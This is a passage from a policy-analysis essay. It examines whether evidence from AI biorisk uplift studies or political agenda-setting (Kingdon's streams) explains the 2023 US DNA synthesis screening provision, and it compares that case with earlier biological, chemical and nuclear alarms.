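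OpenAI published its own trial a few days after RAND's final report. The participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, answered written questions about making a biological threat. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later results were mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning test as a group using only the internet. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result was unwelcome to the company because it added to the case for stricter safeguards.

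In the most demanding study, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. In results published in 2026, 5.2 per cent of those with chatbots (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without (about five). The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences, including the one on the core sequence, was statistically significant.

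Federal actions on screening, as listed by Mehta and Hopkins, rose from four in 2023 to seven in 2024, then fell to three in 2025. If official attention had followed evidence of uplift, it should have fallen in 2024 and risen in 2025. Given the list's limits, this is only weak evidence against the evidence-led account. Still, the main controlled studies came too late to have caused the order, and nothing in the record suggests that their results slowed the government.

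### Why a null result does not refute precaution

None of this makes the order unreasonable. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. So few novices finished in the laboratory trial that it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. For a trial of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, chatbots would have had to raise the rate to about 22 per cent, more than triple the rate without them.

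A small increase in risk can also matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That adds 100 expected deaths a year, but no trial of novices could measure that increase. A trial also measures how a typical volunteer performs, while the worry is about a few unusually capable and determined people.

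Making policy also takes time. The screening rules that followed Biden's October 2023 order were due to reach their final stage in October 2026. The Trump administration then replaced them, and its version takes full effect in October 2027. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones had replaced them by the time the results came out. A government that waited for clear proof of uplift would probably have had no rule ready when the proof arrived.

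Precaution still needs limits, and evidence should be able to weaken a policy just as it should be able to refute a theory. If a large trial with current models found little effect, that would be a good reason to relax expensive restrictions on chatbots. It would matter less for DNA screening, which is cheap and has other justifications.

Precaution justifies acting without waiting for the evidence, but the same reasoning already supported the advisory board's advice in 2006, so it doesn't explain why officials acted in 2023. Hemesath argues that policymakers facing uncertainty fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle, and that the available rules may depend on their values, their country's culture and the situation. If so, officials' choice of precaution itself needs a political explanation.

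### Alarms that ended differently

Comparing similar alarms that had different outcomes would test Kingdon's theory more fairly than studying 2023 alone. An analyst can ask which stream was weak in each case and whether anyone could have seen that weakness beforehand.

| Alarm | Problem | Remedy | Politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology, 2010 | A vivid announcement but no specific threat | Voluntary screening guidance, nearly finished | The president took an interest but had no larger policy to put it in | An advisory report, and the guidance as planned |
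| H5N1 research, 2011–2012 | Two specific experiments | A list of worrying types of experiment from 2004 | Little wider pressure, but federal money had paid for the work | A federal oversight policy within months |
| AI and chemical weapons, 2023 | A well-known demonstration of harmful design | Security rules for chemical plants, due for renewal | Same AI order, but renewal needed Congress | A study, while the rules lapsed |
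| AI and nuclear weapons, 2023 | Scarce material limits an attacker more than missing knowledge | Existing controls on that material | Same AI order | A study |

In May 2010 JCVI announced a bacterial cell that ran on a genome its researchers had synthesised. President Obama asked his bioethics commission for a report the same day, and a House committee held a hearing a week later. In December the commission recommended "prudent vigilance" and no new regulation. The politics stream looks weak in hindsight, but an analyst at the time might well have predicted a stronger response, given the striking event, the interested president and a funding condition that the advisory board had recommended more than three years earlier.

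One visible clue in 2010 was that officials had already chosen voluntary screening in their November 2009 draft. Having that solution ready may have made a stronger one less likely, which is not how people usually apply Kingdon's theory.

The H5N1 alarm began when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the federal advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details. On 29 March 2012 the government told its agencies to review funded research on 15 agents and toxins for seven types of experiment. Those types resembled the seven that Walsh traces to a 2004 National Academies report, so the remedy existed before the alarm, as Kingdon would expect.

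His politics stream is harder to find there, since no election or swing in public mood brought the policy about. A defender could say that politics was favourable because nobody powerful objected, but by that standard the earlier presidents who ignored the funding condition had favourable politics too. The evidence-led account does best on H5N1, because a specific experimental result led within months to a rule about that kind of experiment.

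The chemical case qualifies the claim that only biology had a remedy ready in 2023. A federal programme required plants that held dangerous chemicals to meet security standards, and its legal authority was about to expire. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew it on 25 July, the day Amodei testified, but one senator blocked quick passage and the programme lapsed on 28 July. The programme had little to do with AI, but the same was true of DNA screening until advocates made the connection. The main difference was that Biden could put conditions on research grants by himself, whereas only Congress could renew the chemical programme. Anyone could have identified that obstacle in advance, though Kingdon's three streams don't point to it very directly.

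The nuclear case was the easiest to predict. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments have guarded for decades, so better advice from a chatbot removes less of the difficulty of building one. Legislators who worried about AI and nuclear weapons mostly worried that AI could launch them without human control, which Ed Markey and three members of the House proposed to ban in April 2023.

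In these cases, the federal government acted when the executive branch could use its own funding and officials had not just settled on a weaker measure. These two conditions were visible beforehand, and they separate the cases at least as well as the three streams do. But the pattern comes from a handful of cases with known outcomes, so it has the same weakness as the theories until somebody tests it on new ones.

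### Records that would separate the accounts

Drafts of Biden's order would help most, because they could show when the screening provision first appeared and what its writers cited in support. The evidence-led account would be much stronger if the writers started from tests of GPT-4 and then looked for a remedy. A paragraph on DNA orders that was circulating before anyone mentioned chatbots would instead greatly strengthen the case that the provision was a solution in search of a problem. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can generally begin requesting Biden's White House papers in January 2030, though confidential advice can stay closed until 2037. The public can request agencies' own files sooner.

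Researchers could interview officials now, though memories fade and people tend to remember themselves as more farsighted than they were. Kingdon avoided much of this by interviewing people year after year during the events, and by asking what was occupying them rather than why a policy had succeeded. A similar study of AI policy would have to include officials who worked on chemical or nuclear risks and got less attention. Their accounts might show whether they had proposals that the White House turned down.

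The third kind of record would extend the missing quarterly count of AI and biological weapons to chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and cover agencies and newspapers as well as Congress. If all four series rose together in 2023, the cause was probably AI politics in general. If each rose after an advance in the relevant AI capability, the evidence-led account would be more convincing. The cyber series would be especially useful because the evidence changed on a known date, with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.
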